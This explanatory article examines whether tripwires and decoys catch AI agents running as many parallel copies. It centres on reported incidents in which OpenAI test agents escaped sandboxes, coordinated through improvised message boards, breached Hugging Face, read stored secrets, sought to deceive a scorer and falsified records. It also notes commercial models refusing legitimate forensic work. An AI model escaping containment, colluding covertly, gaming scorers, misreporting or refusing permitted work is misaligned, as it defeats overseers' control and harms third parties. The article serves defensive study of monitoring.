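# Do tripwires still catch AI systems that run as many parallel copies?

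## What tripwires are, and what running many copies means

In computer security and AI safety, a tripwire is a planted object or a preset limit that raises an alarm when someone or something touches or crosses it. The name comes from the wire that soldiers stretch across a path to set off a flare or a mine. A defender who uses tripwires doesn't have to judge every action a program or person takes, and only needs to know where nobody has a reason to go. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from one human intruder or one AI agent at a time. An agent is a language model that works through a task by itself, running commands and opening files as it goes. AI companies now run thousands of agents at once, and some of them can pass information to one another.

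### Decoys and limits

A honeytoken, also called a canary token, is decoy data, such as a fake credential, that no legitimate task needs. *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions* gives the classic forms: a user account nobody should use, a file nobody should open and a link nobody should click. Any contact with a honeytoken therefore breaks the rules, which is why *PHANTOM* (2026), a paper on making decoys resemble an organisation's real secrets, treats the resulting alert as highly trustworthy.

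A version for AI agents appeared in December 2026 in Anthropic's *Containing AI agents with honeytokens* (2026). *Anthropic tests digital tripwires for AI agents escaping their sandboxes* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how it works. The defender writes a random string of at least eight characters somewhere the agent should stay out of, such as a directory outside its sandbox. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) defines a sandbox as an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks an agent can reach. The output of each command the agent runs becomes part of the next request to the model, so if the agent has read the decoy, the string appears in that request. A filter finds the string and returns an error before the request reaches the model. Older honeytokens tend to trigger an alarm later, only when somebody tries to use the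 fake credential at the service it appears to unlock, which the defender monitors.

A honeypot is a decoy system or service that a defender sets up and watches for intruders. The essay *Honeypots for AI Agents* gives the traditional example of a fake login server on a company network, which no employee has any reason to connect to. Thinkst's *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026), a vendor's account of its own product, describes a newer decoy, a web server that greets any visiting agent, offers to help with its task, and asks it questions, such as which systems it plans to approach next. The conversation itself triggers the alert, which is more dependable than the agent's answers. In Thinkst's tests, one agent made up an identifying key.

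A threshold alarm fires when a measured quantity, such as failed logins per hour, passes a limit. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026), a laboratory study of small language models attacking a mock records service, used one alongside a honeytoken, which in this case was a planted fake key. The service ended an agent's session after twelve requests to decoy pages or a single use of the key. One use of the key is suspicious because nobody needs it, but honest people mistype passwords, so someone has to decide how many failed logins should trigger an alarm. A lower limit catches more misuse but also stops more people who have merely forgotten a password.

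All of these devices are limited by their coverage, which is the share of the places or actions open to an agent that carry an alarm. *Honeypots for AI Agents* gives the mundane example of credentials planted where tools normally look for them. An agent whose instructions point it to an unusual folder will never come across them, so even if it is doing something it should not, it won't set off that alarm.

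### The word in AI safety

The term "tripwire" in AI safety goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom listed tripwires among the methods of "capability control", which limit what an AI system can do without changing its goals. *Superintelligence 13*, Grace's (2014) summary for a reading group, describes operators who test the system without its knowledge and switch it off if it oversteps a boundary they have set. The boundary can concern the system's behaviour, its abilities or its content. The operators may also add honeypots, which draw a system with bad aims into an action that reveals them. *Tripwire*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion takes place, similarly describes a mechanism that detects signs of misalignment (roughly, aims that differ from what the developers intended) and shuts the system down automatically.

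Both definitions include the shutdown. A security engineer's honeytoken usually just alerts someone, who then decides what to do. The difference may not matter much with one slow intruder, but it matters a good deal when the intruder is a group of programs that work through the night. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) goes further than Bostrom and builds the tripwire into the system's own goal. If an AI that wants to be shut down learned how to escape human control, it would use its freedom to shut itself down.

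Company safety policies use "tripwire" in a different sense. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) sets out "tripwire capabilities", which are abilities, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon, that oblige a developer to have stronger safeguards in place once a model has them. They concern what a model could do, whereas a honeytoken reacts to what a running agent has just done. A canary release, which means giving new software to a small share of users first, is unrelated to a canary token despite the similar name.

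### Instances and how they connect

An instance, or copy, is one running session of a model, with its own task and its own context (the text it has in view). Many instances can share the same weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine how the model responds. Instances with the same weights tend to behave alike in similar situations, but one has no access to what another has seen unless that information is passed between them. Correlated copies are instances that behave alike towards a trap because they share weights, instructions or information. If one of them leaves a badly placed decoy untouched, a thousand others on the same task may well do the same.

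How the instances connect makes a large difference, and current practice offers three arrangements.

**Isolated parallel runs** have no contact with one another. Developers test models this way, giving each instance its own copy of the environment. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet during such tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The review covered 141,006 runs (quoted in Willison, 2026). Six were involved in the incidents, and four of those affected the same organisation. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, each incident involved a single instance working alone for between 10 and 34 hours. So four runs of one model reached the same real target, apparently without communicating, which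 makes them a clear example of correlated copies.

**A parent agent with subagents** has a built-in communication channel, because the parent divides up a task, starts other instances to do the parts and collects what they return. An alarm set off by a subagent can reach the parent through this channel. In Anthropic's honeytoken scheme, Pogorelec explains, the error that a blocked subagent receives contains the decoy string by default. If the parent copies that error into its next request, the filter blocks the parent too. The parent also learns that something has gone wrong, and Anthropic warns that it may then look for a way around the error.

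**Separate runs that find a common channel** can coordinate without anyone having planned it. *The Great Escape* (Fetterman, 2026) reports that, starting in June 2026, OpenAI models on internal training and evaluation tasks got out of their environments and came to coordinate through public internet services. Fetterman, who writes for Cisco's security research group Talos, calls the result a swarm, "a group of AI agents exhibiting coordinated behavior toward a shared objective", and sets no minimum number. This is a problem for defenders because the runs are supposed to be isolated, so an operator who built no channel between them will not be monitoring one.

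### How many copies run at once

The best-documented large run worked on a mathematics problem. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (September 2026) presents a solution to a question about the equations of fluid flow that had been open for roughly 90 years. On the order of 10,000 agents, running at the same time, found it about 88 hours after the first agents started. If all of them had run throughout, that would be 880,000 hours of work, or about a century. OpenAI divided the agents into groups that could talk internally, encouraged different groups to try different approaches, and after a while used another AI tool to gather the most useful findings and pass them between groups. As with a parent and its subagents, the operator supplied the communication channels, though OpenAI describes the agents as peers and mentions no parent.

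Work on this one problem took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens of output (a token is a piece of text, often shorter than a word). Over 88 hours, that is more than eight messages and some 400,000 tokens every second. No staff could read that much in real time, so any monitoring of such a run has to be largely automatic. A smaller group of nearly 100 agents settled a related question about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. Runs like these are expensive, but a large company can afford them. Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it attempted would cost 15 million dollars at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model weaker than the one that did the work.

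Isolated runs reach even larger totals, though over a longer time. A later search by Anthropic covered 481 million transcripts, according to the headline of The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. A tripwire for that many runs has to correctly classify an enormous number of harmless sessions as well as a handful of bad ones.

### Hits and false alarms

Two rates describe how well a tripwire separates the bad sessions from the harmless ones. Every session falls into one of four boxes.

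| | The instance does what the tripwire should catch | The instance does legitimate work |
|---|---|---|
| **The tripwire fires** | Hit | False alarm |
| **The tripwire stays silent** | Miss | Correct silence |

The hit rate is the probability that a tripwire fires when an instance does what the tripwire is meant to catch, or hits divided by hits plus misses. The false-alarm rate is the probability that it fires on legitimate activity, or false alarms divided by all cases of legitimate activity. A defender needs both rates, because a tripwire that always fires has a perfect hit rate but also flags all legitimate activity. The number of alarms that people have to review also depends on how many instances are running and how many of them misbehave.

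Which sessions belong in the left-hand column depends on what the tripwire is meant to catch. In one of Ghifiardi's experiments, a small model attacked the mock records service 20 times, each time with a planted key in the place where a real one had previously leaked. In 19 sessions it used the planted key and lost its access. In the other, it read the page containing the planted key, tried a different credential that the service did not recognise, and then ran out of turns. That session is a miss if the tripwire is meant to catch attempts to export the records, and the hit rate is 95%. If the tripwire is meant to catch use of the planted key, the session does not belong in the column and the hit rate is 100%. Published hit rates for decoys often depend on choices of this kind.

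Decoys should cause almost no false alarms, since legitimate users have no reason to touch them. *Honeypots for AI Agents* puts the false-alarm rate of a network honeypot near zero for this reason, though it acknowledges that on a shared machine a colleague may find a planted credential and use it for real work. The assumption is even less reliable for legitimate AI agents. In another of Ghifiardi's trials, an agent with an honest task had the correct key in its instructions, but it came across the bait, chose it over its own key and was cut off. In a later trial, an honest agent saw the bait and left it alone. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, but the first shows that a legitimate agent may use a decoy even when its task doesn't require it.

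So far, each instance has had its own alarm. A defender can also use pooled detection, adding up weak evidence from many instances before deciding whether to raise an alarm. The two rates then apply to the group, and a session that would be unremarkable by itself may help trigger the alarm.

### What counts as catching

A hit in the table is only the start of a catch. The alarm has to fire, someone or something has to recognise what it means, and the activity then has to stop before the damage is done. Each step can fail even if the others would have worked.

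Recognition is the step people most often take for granted. Anthropic's coding agent used to ask its user for permission at each turn, and according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026), users approved roughly 93% of the requests, paying less attention to each as the number grew. Many of those approvals were no doubt right, but a warning that arrives in the same form as a hundred routine questions has a fair chance of getting the same answer. Evidence can also go unread. In August, while assembling material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found that the search in its July review had missed a set of transcripts in which the model had internet access. These contained a fourth incident, from January.

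The last step is to stop the activity, and response time is how long that takes after a tripwire fires. It can be very short when the response is automated. When an attacker logged in to a honeypot in Ghifiardi's cloud test, at most 303 milliseconds passed between the start of the login and the first refused request. That is a single measurement in a small laboratory, with the response set up in advance. A slower example is the fake cloud key mentioned in *Honeypots for AI Agents*, whose alert arrives minutes after the key is used. The investigation begins only after that alert.

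"The activity" is also ambiguous when there are several instances. Ghifiardi gave each agent in a group its own identity, so that the service could block the one that had used the planted key without blocking the others. This is useful if the others are doing nothing wrong, but if they share the blocked agent's task, they will carry on with it.

### Why more copies might help, and why they might not

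One intuition is that running more copies helps the defender, because each copy is another chance to trigger a tripwire, and a single trigger may be enough to expose the whole group. If the copies act independently, the probability that all of them avoid every tripwire falls quickly as their number grows.

The opposite intuition is that copies work together like colleagues. If they have a way to communicate, they can share what they learn about an obstacle. They can also divide the work, so that each does only a small part and the team finishes sooner. Fetterman quotes a rule of thumb from Noam Brown of OpenAI, in which four agents do a job in half the time at twice the cost. Suppose a job takes one agent eight hours and trips a wire in the first few minutes, and a person looks at the alerts six hours later. A lone agent would still have about two hours of work left, while a team of four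 would have finished about two hours earlier.

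## The OpenAI agents that reached Hugging Face: which alarms fired and what followed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No other case shows in such detail how a company's alarms perform against many copies of a model. Several of the alarms worked, but 68 days passed between the first note that one agent left for others and the afternoon OpenAI began shutting down the tests.

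Two long accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI published a technical report on its own systems and its response. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, wrote the other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). It reconstructs what the agents did and wrote, mostly between 7 and 13 July.

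The table takes the signals in order and applies the three steps of a catch to each one.

| Date (2026) | Signal | Did an alarm fire? | Did anyone understand it? | Did it stop anything? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | First note from one agent to others | None on record | No | No |
| Late May | A team sees agents using a message board and the internet | No, people noticed | Not the leaders of incident response | No |
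| 27 June | Port-sweep alert | Yes | Responders found the message board but let the run continue | No |
| 4–5 July | Outage, then an alert | Yes | As a break-in to one server | Yes, for about two days |
| 8 July | New message board | None on record | No | No |
| 11–13 July | Signals at Hugging Face | Yes | Late | Yes, on 13 July |
| 19 July | Alert about unusual identity requests | Yes | Yes, though the link to Hugging Face took another day | Yes, after five and a half hours |

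### A package store within everyone's reach

Most of the agents in the July attack were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent must find and use a weakness in software. OpenAI runs it without the filters that keep its public models from doing such work, to measure the models' full ability. The agents are supposed to run in isolation and without direct internet access, but many of their sandboxes could reach the same Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI hosted internally so that agents could install tools. They also shared a login for it.

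OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% are impossible to solve in the intended way. An agent with an impossible task and a large budget has plenty of time to explore. Of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another, 93% were among the unsolved 198. OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason more were more likely to reach the message board.

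### May and June: a note, an observation and an alert

On 12 May, during a training run, an agent needed a database file it could not reach. It left a note in the package store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day other agents found notes like this one, and over time the store became a message board.

OpenAI's account mentions no alarm at this stage, which is unsurprising because the agents were using a login that OpenAI had given them and did not need to exploit any weakness. Every agent also had a legitimate reason to visit the store, so an alarm on visits would have been useless. An alarm on any file that an agent wrote might have worked better. The agents needed to download packages, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they needed to write files of their own. If they didn't, this alarm would have caused few false alarms. It would have fired on 20 April, when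 the first such file appeared, three weeks before the first note.

By 26 May some agents had found a way to the internet through the store, partly by using information on the board. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the board and noticed internet access that broke the rules. OpenAI does not say what the team did next. The team's findings did not lead anyone to stop the agents, and nearly six weeks later the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know that the board existed.

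The first automatic alert on record came on 27 June, a day after agents had gained administrator control of the package store. A security monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, a systematic check of which services on a network respond. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the store as a message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI gives no reason for the decision, though a port sweep can easily look like assigned work in a test of hacking skill.

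This is the hardest of the missed signals to excuse, because the alarm worked and the responders' investigation was largely correct and found the important facts. They misjudged how much those facts mattered, and the agents kept control of the store for another eight days.

### The outage and the restart

Late on 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded the package store and it went down. An alert followed on 5 July. Responders investigating it found an administrator account that nobody at OpenAI had authorised, along with other signs of a takeover. They took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials, closed the weakness they had found and built a fresh copy. They also told JFrog, which makes the product.

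The number of agents probably helped the defender here, since a single agent would have been less likely to bring down the server. But the alarm depended on an accident, and a group of the same size that put less load on the store could have carried on.

The repair addressed the server but not the agents' communication. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter companion to the technical report, the rebuild wiped the message board only as a side effect. The leaders handling the incident did not know about the board or understand the significance of agents talking to one another, although other responders at the company had found it on 27 June.

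The new store came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, and OpenAI's event log lists three failed attempts to reach outside addresses through it later that day. OpenAI allowed its cybersecurity tests to resume on 7 July. The first successful attempt came at 00:06 on 8 July, so the repair worked for just under 47 hours. The earliest test runs that Wijk and colleagues examined had started only about three hours before that attempt.

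The log records no alert for the three failed attempts. Similarly, on 9 July OpenAI's network controls refused an agent's connection to the internet, and the agent then found another way out. A block stops one attempt, but unless it also alerts someone, the same agent or the next one can keep trying.

### The second message board

On 8 July agents found a new way to leave messages in the rebuilt store. Most of these agents were instances of an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work well with other agents. Part of that training took place while the first board was in use. OpenAI believes this training reinforced the habit of improvising channels, so wiping the store did not remove it.

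The new tests involved at least tens of thousands of agents. Within three hours of the first message on the main board, over 50 agents had posted almost 1,200 messages there. By the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. If 20,000 agents were running, a low reading of "tens of thousands", about 6% of them used the board. Those that did had usually received an impossible task. Copies of the same model can therefore behave quite differently on different tasks, and a test of a few copies on ordinary tasks might have shown nothing unusual.

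OpenAI reports no alert of its own between the restart and 19 July, although the agents did little to hide what they were doing. One reasoned that "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it", and continued. OpenAI already had chain-of-thought monitors, AI systems that read a model's written reasoning as it works, but did not run them on these tests. That is the main reason for the lack of alerts, so we cannot infer from it how often a running monitor would have missed the behaviour.

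The agents soon worked out how to produce the answer to any ExploitGym task. They then spent days looking for a way to deceive an automated scorer. They had concluded from the benchmark's published paper that this scorer would check how they got the answer, but OpenAI's version of the test made no such check.

Some agents ran experiments that could end their own run or make their task impossible to finish, so that the rest could learn from the results. They reported what they could to the board beforehand or along the way. Other agents recruited them, often choosing those with little budget left, and pressured some that hesitated. Defenders usually assume that an intruder wants to avoid a trap because getting caught ends the intrusion. A group like this one may accept losing a copy to learn how an obstacle works.

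Any of the agents might have served as an alarm by trying to tell a person what was going on. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none in which one tried. Some agents wrote that they saw no way to do it. A few judged the hacking unethical and stayed out of it, but their refusal gave the defender no warning.

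Agents have also communicated through sites that a developer does not control. A separate group posted about 18,000 messages on a German wiki that it used as a message board. An alarm on a company's own package store cannot detect such messages.

### Hugging Face, 11 to 13 July

On the morning of 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face logins, 14 by OpenAI's count, that someone had left exposed on the internet, and posted them to the board. Early the next day the same agent got a Hugging Face server to release internal data, and by the afternoon another agent was running commands there. In under 13 hours the agents went from one compromised machine to administrator access in several parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure. They ran code on 41 production servers in all.

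About 700 agents took part in the attack. Of the 533 that were active on the board while it was growing, over 90% joined, up from about 20% before the first agent got in. The pace of the attack increased as a result. Investigators recovered 1,135 actions from Friday 10 July and 7,677 from the next day, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT firm noze of a document that Hugging Face released on 27 July. A defender who judged the threat by Friday's activity would have been badly unprepared for this increase.

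According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses a language model to separate serious security signals from everyday noise, and a combination of several signals alerted it to the break-in. This method is close to pooled detection, except that it combined different kinds of evidence and did not depend on knowing how many agents were involved. According to noze's summary, however, several security layers produced signals during the attack, but the system failed to raise their severity, and nobody put them together while the agents were still active.

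The two accounts are compatible if the evidence was pieced together late. The last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, about 58 hours after the first release of internal data and after the security team had cut the agents' access. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend delayed its response.

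Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the roughly 17,600 recovered actions failed. Alarms are often set to detect failed actions, but this many are harder to interpret than to detect. Hugging Face needed AI to reconstruct what had happened, and the commercial models it tried first refused much of the work because the material looked like an attack, so it switched to an open model on its own machines.

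It also wasn't obvious from the outside that there were hundreds of attackers. The company's first statement described a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, but the later timeline, quoted at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), calls the intruder "the agent". Many copies working through the same outside server can look like one very busy intruder.

Hugging Face's response was only part of what slowed the attack. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them, because none of the agents had discussed running out of budget at that time. Activity had already fallen a good deal by the time Hugging Face locked out the rest, so the end of the attack is a poor measure of how well Hugging Face's alarms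 worked.

### The alert of 19 July

After the attack on Hugging Face, agents kept moving through OpenAI's own research network. A monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related requests involving the package store at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later.

The agents kept acting between the alert and the response. At 14:43 they were reading 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. At 15:59 they gained full control of an underlying machine, and at 16:48 one of them created a new administrator account. Every agent action that day for which OpenAI's log gives a time came after the alert. This was the company's most successful alarm, in that it fired, people understood it and they stopped the tests. It would have prevented far more if they had responded within minutes.

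The alert had nothing to do with Hugging Face, and at first OpenAI did not connect it to the break-in there. Hugging Face had announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI had got in touch the next day as a worried customer. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI found out after it asked Hugging Face on 20 July to revoke credentials it had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attacker had used them. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives this week-long delay as the main reason for calling OpenAI's monitoring inadequate.

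The response continued after the tests were stopped. In the first hours of 20 July, responders disabled 311 areas of the package store that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. OpenAI reported that all work with the research model's family was shut down by 23 July, but then found one more version still running and stopped it on 29 July.

### Would other safeguards have caught it?

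OpenAI's report mentions no decoys in its research environment before the incident. The alarms that fired there reacted to side effects of the agents' activity: a port sweep, an overloaded server and odd identity requests. The case therefore doesn't show how often honeytokens catch a large group of agents. A planted credential would have had a fair chance of catching these ones, since they searched widely for logins, tried them and shared the ones that worked. OpenAI now plans to use "deception-based tripwires" but hasn't said what they consist of.

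OpenAI also argues that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the activity. Part of the evidence for this is weak. The filters on those products would have flagged the agents' ExploitGym output, but they would presumably have flagged honest attempts too, because the whole benchmark consists of attacking software. That is why OpenAI turns the filters off for such tests. Their flags would therefore not have shown which agents had strayed from the assigned work.

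Better evidence comes from "auto-review", a feature in which a second model checks an agent's riskier commands before they run. In preliminary experiments on records from the incident, it flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. OpenAI doesn't say how often it would flag legitimate actions. OpenAI also found that the instructions and software around its public products can make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during these tests. That result is about prevention, so it doesn't show that an alarm would have worked.

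OpenAI says the chain-of-thought monitoring it now uses would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, given how openly the agents reasoned. But OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors at detecting this kind of behaviour, so testing them on the same incident probably overstates how well they would do on a new one. An earlier alert would also have helped only if the response had been better than the one on 27 June, two weeks before the breach.

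An agent may also falsify its own records, which could mislead any monitor that relies on them. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of their collection, in which agents had falsified something. All the cases they saw were small tests. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors use. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless the monitors use a different record from the one the investigators received.

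### How far the two investigations reach

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though the company gave them free use of its models for the analysis. OpenAI supplied the data and could remove confidential details. The three investigators believe they saw a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the main board. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so they left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them. The message and agent counts are probably roughly right because they rest largely on simple searches, but the descriptions of the agents' goals are less certain.

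The investigators did not examine the alarms, which is a bigger limitation here. Their agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, OpenAI's own response, and everything after 13 July. OpenAI is therefore the only source on which of its alerts fired and how its staff interpreted them, and it does not explain why on-call staff let the run continue in June. Its conclusion also varies slightly between documents. OpenAI wrote in the technical report that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in the companion piece that they "should have".

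### What OpenAI changed

By late August OpenAI required chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For models of the more capable Astra class, the rule also covers other tool use. The company aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of discovering concerning activity, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. It is also writing rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents. Such a rule would have required the team that saw the message board in late May to report it.

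The largest change is that responders now have 30 minutes after a severe alert to establish that it is a false alarm, and if they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The port sweep on 27 June was real, so this rule would have called for a pause if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe. On 19 July, a pause 30 minutes after the alert would have come at 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. OpenAI is also building tools to halt all runs of a given test or type of agent at once, and it eventually wants severe alerts to trigger a shutdown without waiting for a person.

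## How often a single AI agent sets off a decoy

None of the alarms that fired in OpenAI's research network came from a decoy, so evidence on decoys has to come from other sources. In a recent experiment by Anthropic, honeytokens would have interrupted 93% of sandbox escapes. In another recent experiment, by a company that sells decoys, AI attackers touched a decoy in every run. Any estimate for a thousand copies has to start from figures like these, but the two experiments measured different things.

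### Refusing a request that contains a token

Anthropic calls the filter in its honeytoken scheme an inference hook. An inference hook is a program that receives each request just before inference, the computation in which a model reads the request and produces an answer.

The defender first chooses places where an agent has no reason to go. Pogorelec lists four: directories outside the files that a sandbox shares, keys among the secrets of Kubernetes (a widely used system for running software across many machines), the names of servers where no agent should run, and network services outside the agent's assigned scope. A server's name is a good choice because many routine commands print it, so an agent on the wrong machine will probably pick it up without looking for it. The string should be random, so that it doesn't turn up by chance, and short enough that the agent's software doesn't cut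 it off when shortening long output.

The defender then registers the string as a "refusal string", and the hook blocks any later request that contains it. Customers of Claude Enterprise, Anthropic's service for organisations, can register strings themselves. Anthropic has also released an open-source program that does this check. It scans hundreds of megabytes per second on one processor core, which is fast enough to check every agent.

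This kind of block tends to last because an agent's software normally sends the whole conversation with every request. Once the token is in the conversation, every later request includes it, and the session is stuck until something removes the token. A parent agent also gets stuck if it copies a blocked subagent's error message, because the message contains the token. If the message left out the token, the parent would keep working, with no information except that a subagent had failed.

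However, anyone who learns the string can put it into an organisation's prompts and block its legitimate requests. The organisation then has to replace the string to restore service. Each customer's strings apply only to its own traffic, so this can't disable other organisations' agents.

### An evaluation that tempts agents outside

To test the method, Anthropic needed many agents that escape their sandboxes. It got them from Siren, an evaluation by O'Rahilly and Kaviani that covers more than 1,700 scenarios in 26 sandboxes. Each sandbox has a deliberate weakness, such as a misconfiguration or a publicly known vulnerability. Anthropic ran every sandbox inside a hardened virtual machine without internet access, so an agent that escaped its sandbox could do no harm.

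*Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes the test setup. Each agent had a routine maintenance task, and a file, a credential or an imitation internet service outside the sandbox could help with it. The instructions might stress urgency or ask the agent to search, but they never told or allowed it to leave the sandbox. The models ran without the safeguards Anthropic builds into its products.

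In these conditions the newest models in the test, the Claude 5.5 family and Mythos 5.2, reached outside the sandbox or tried to in 21 to 32% of scenarios. They used outside resources without reasonable authorisation in only 0.6 to 1.6% of scenarios, compared with 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for the older Mythos 5. A token outside the sandbox would therefore mostly catch newer models that had looked around and done nothing more. Those alarms would be useful to a defender who wants to know about every escape, but most would be a distraction to one who only cares about misuse.

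The number of alarms also depends heavily on what the agent has been told. When Anthropic added instructions that described the sandbox and its limits and told the model to stop and report if it lacked permission, models reached outside the sandbox 68 to 96% less often. For the newest models, the rate fell to about 2% or lower. If honeytokens caught 93% of these models' escapes in both cases, a thousand runs would produce roughly 200 to 300 alarms without the extra instructions and fewer than 20 with them. A defender who sees few alarms can't tell from that alone whether the agents are behaving well or the decoys are in the wrong places.

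### What the 93% measures

The honeytoken test used recordings of Siren sessions. Anthropic's red team, which looks for weaknesses in the company's own systems, had logged an escape whenever a tripwire outside the inner sandbox fired. The team then replayed the sessions to see how often a honeytoken appeared in the text the model received.

Pogorelec reports that 1,294 of 1,753 sessions had a recorded escape, and that honeytokens would have blocked at least one request in 1,209 of those (93%) and missed the other 85. In 11 of the 1,209 sessions, the model had already seen the secret before the block. Excluding them barely changes the percentage, but a late block is of little use if the secret is a password, because the model only has to read it once.

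The 93% is a share of recorded escapes. If an agent got out without setting off the first tripwire, the session counted as having no escape, so the figure measures how often a second alarm would have fired when the first one did. Anthropic had also built the weaknesses and temptations itself and knew where an escaped agent was likely to go. A company protecting its own systems has to guess these things, and would presumably fix any weakness it knew about.

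The sessions were not typical of recent models either. Agents escaped in 74% of them, whereas the newest models reached outside the sandbox in 21 to 32% of theirs. There was about one session per scenario, so the recordings may come from a single run through the scenarios by one model that escaped unusually often. Many escapes help in measuring a hit rate, but a model that searches everything outside its sandbox is easier to catch than one that looks around briefly and goes back.

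There were also only 26 sandboxes for the 1,294 escapes, or about 50 escapes per sandbox on average, so the distribution of the 85 misses matters a good deal. If the misses were spread evenly, each copy would have a similar chance of being caught wherever it ran. If they came mainly from two sandboxes with badly placed tokens, nearly every copy in those two would get past the token, and running more copies there would hardly help the defender.

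### What happens after the first block

No agent in the replay encountered a live honeytoken. For an agent that knows nothing about the method, the replay is still a fair substitute for a live test up to the first block. The hook refuses the request that contains the token, so the model would not have seen the token by then and would have had no reason to act differently.

The recording can't show what would have happened after that point, because the recorded agent carried on as if nothing had happened, whereas in a live run its software would have received an error. The agent's parent, or a person who saw the error, might then have stopped the task, reported the error, looked for a way around it or started a new session that avoided the same place. It is quite possible that honeytokens interrupt 93% of escapes but stop far fewer of them for good.

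A replay also gives the model no chance to learn. Anthropic has published the method, so later models may read about it in their training data. A model that expects hidden strings outside its sandbox may stay inside, which would be good for the defender, or it may be more careful about what it reads once it is out. Only a test with live tokens could show which happens.

### Attack agents in a cloud account

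Siren's agents had ordinary work to do, whereas Tracebit tests its decoys on agents whose job is to break in. Tracebit sells these decoys, which it calls canaries, for cloud accounts. They include fake entries in the services where companies store passwords and keys. Tracebit acknowledges its commercial interest, describing AI attackers as an "existential threat" to a company like itself because its business depends on whether its decoys still fool them.

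Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* reports a November 2026 test in which the attackers used ARTEX, a tool that gives a team of AI agents a goal and leaves them to work out how to reach it. Google's incident responders have seen real attackers use ARTEX in cloud environments. The tool's developer withdrew the original in October, but modified versions remain in circulation. Tracebit ran one of these versions 59 times in a replica of a company's account on AWS, Amazon's cloud service. The agents began with limited permissions and touched a canary, or decoy, in all 59 runs.

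| Model running in ARTEX | Runs | Median time to first canary touch | Runs that reached an objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | 10 | 1 min 31 s | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 10 | 1 min 46 s | 2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 9 | 2 min 43 s | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 10 | 3 min 54 s | 1 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 10 | 4 min 6 s | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 12 min 36 s | 0 |

An objective here means something an attacker would want, such as protected data or higher privileges. With five of the six models, the median first touch of a decoy came within five minutes. The alert also identified the account the agents were using, which gives a responder a starting point for investigating. In one real intrusion Google described, an ARTEX agent left 240 log entries during a single stage of the attack, which somebody had to pick out from everything else that happened in the same hour.

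Agents touched a decoy in all 59 runs, which is strong evidence of a high hit rate in this account, though the true rate could still be as low as about 95%. The uncertainty is much larger for a single model with ten runs, where touching a decoy every time is compatible with a true rate of around 75%.

Tracebit had also added nine traps to the account besides the canaries. It calls them Context Bombs and designs them to waste an agent's time or steer it away from real targets. An agent that spends longer on false leads has more chances to touch a canary, so the 59 runs don't give the hit rate for canaries alone.

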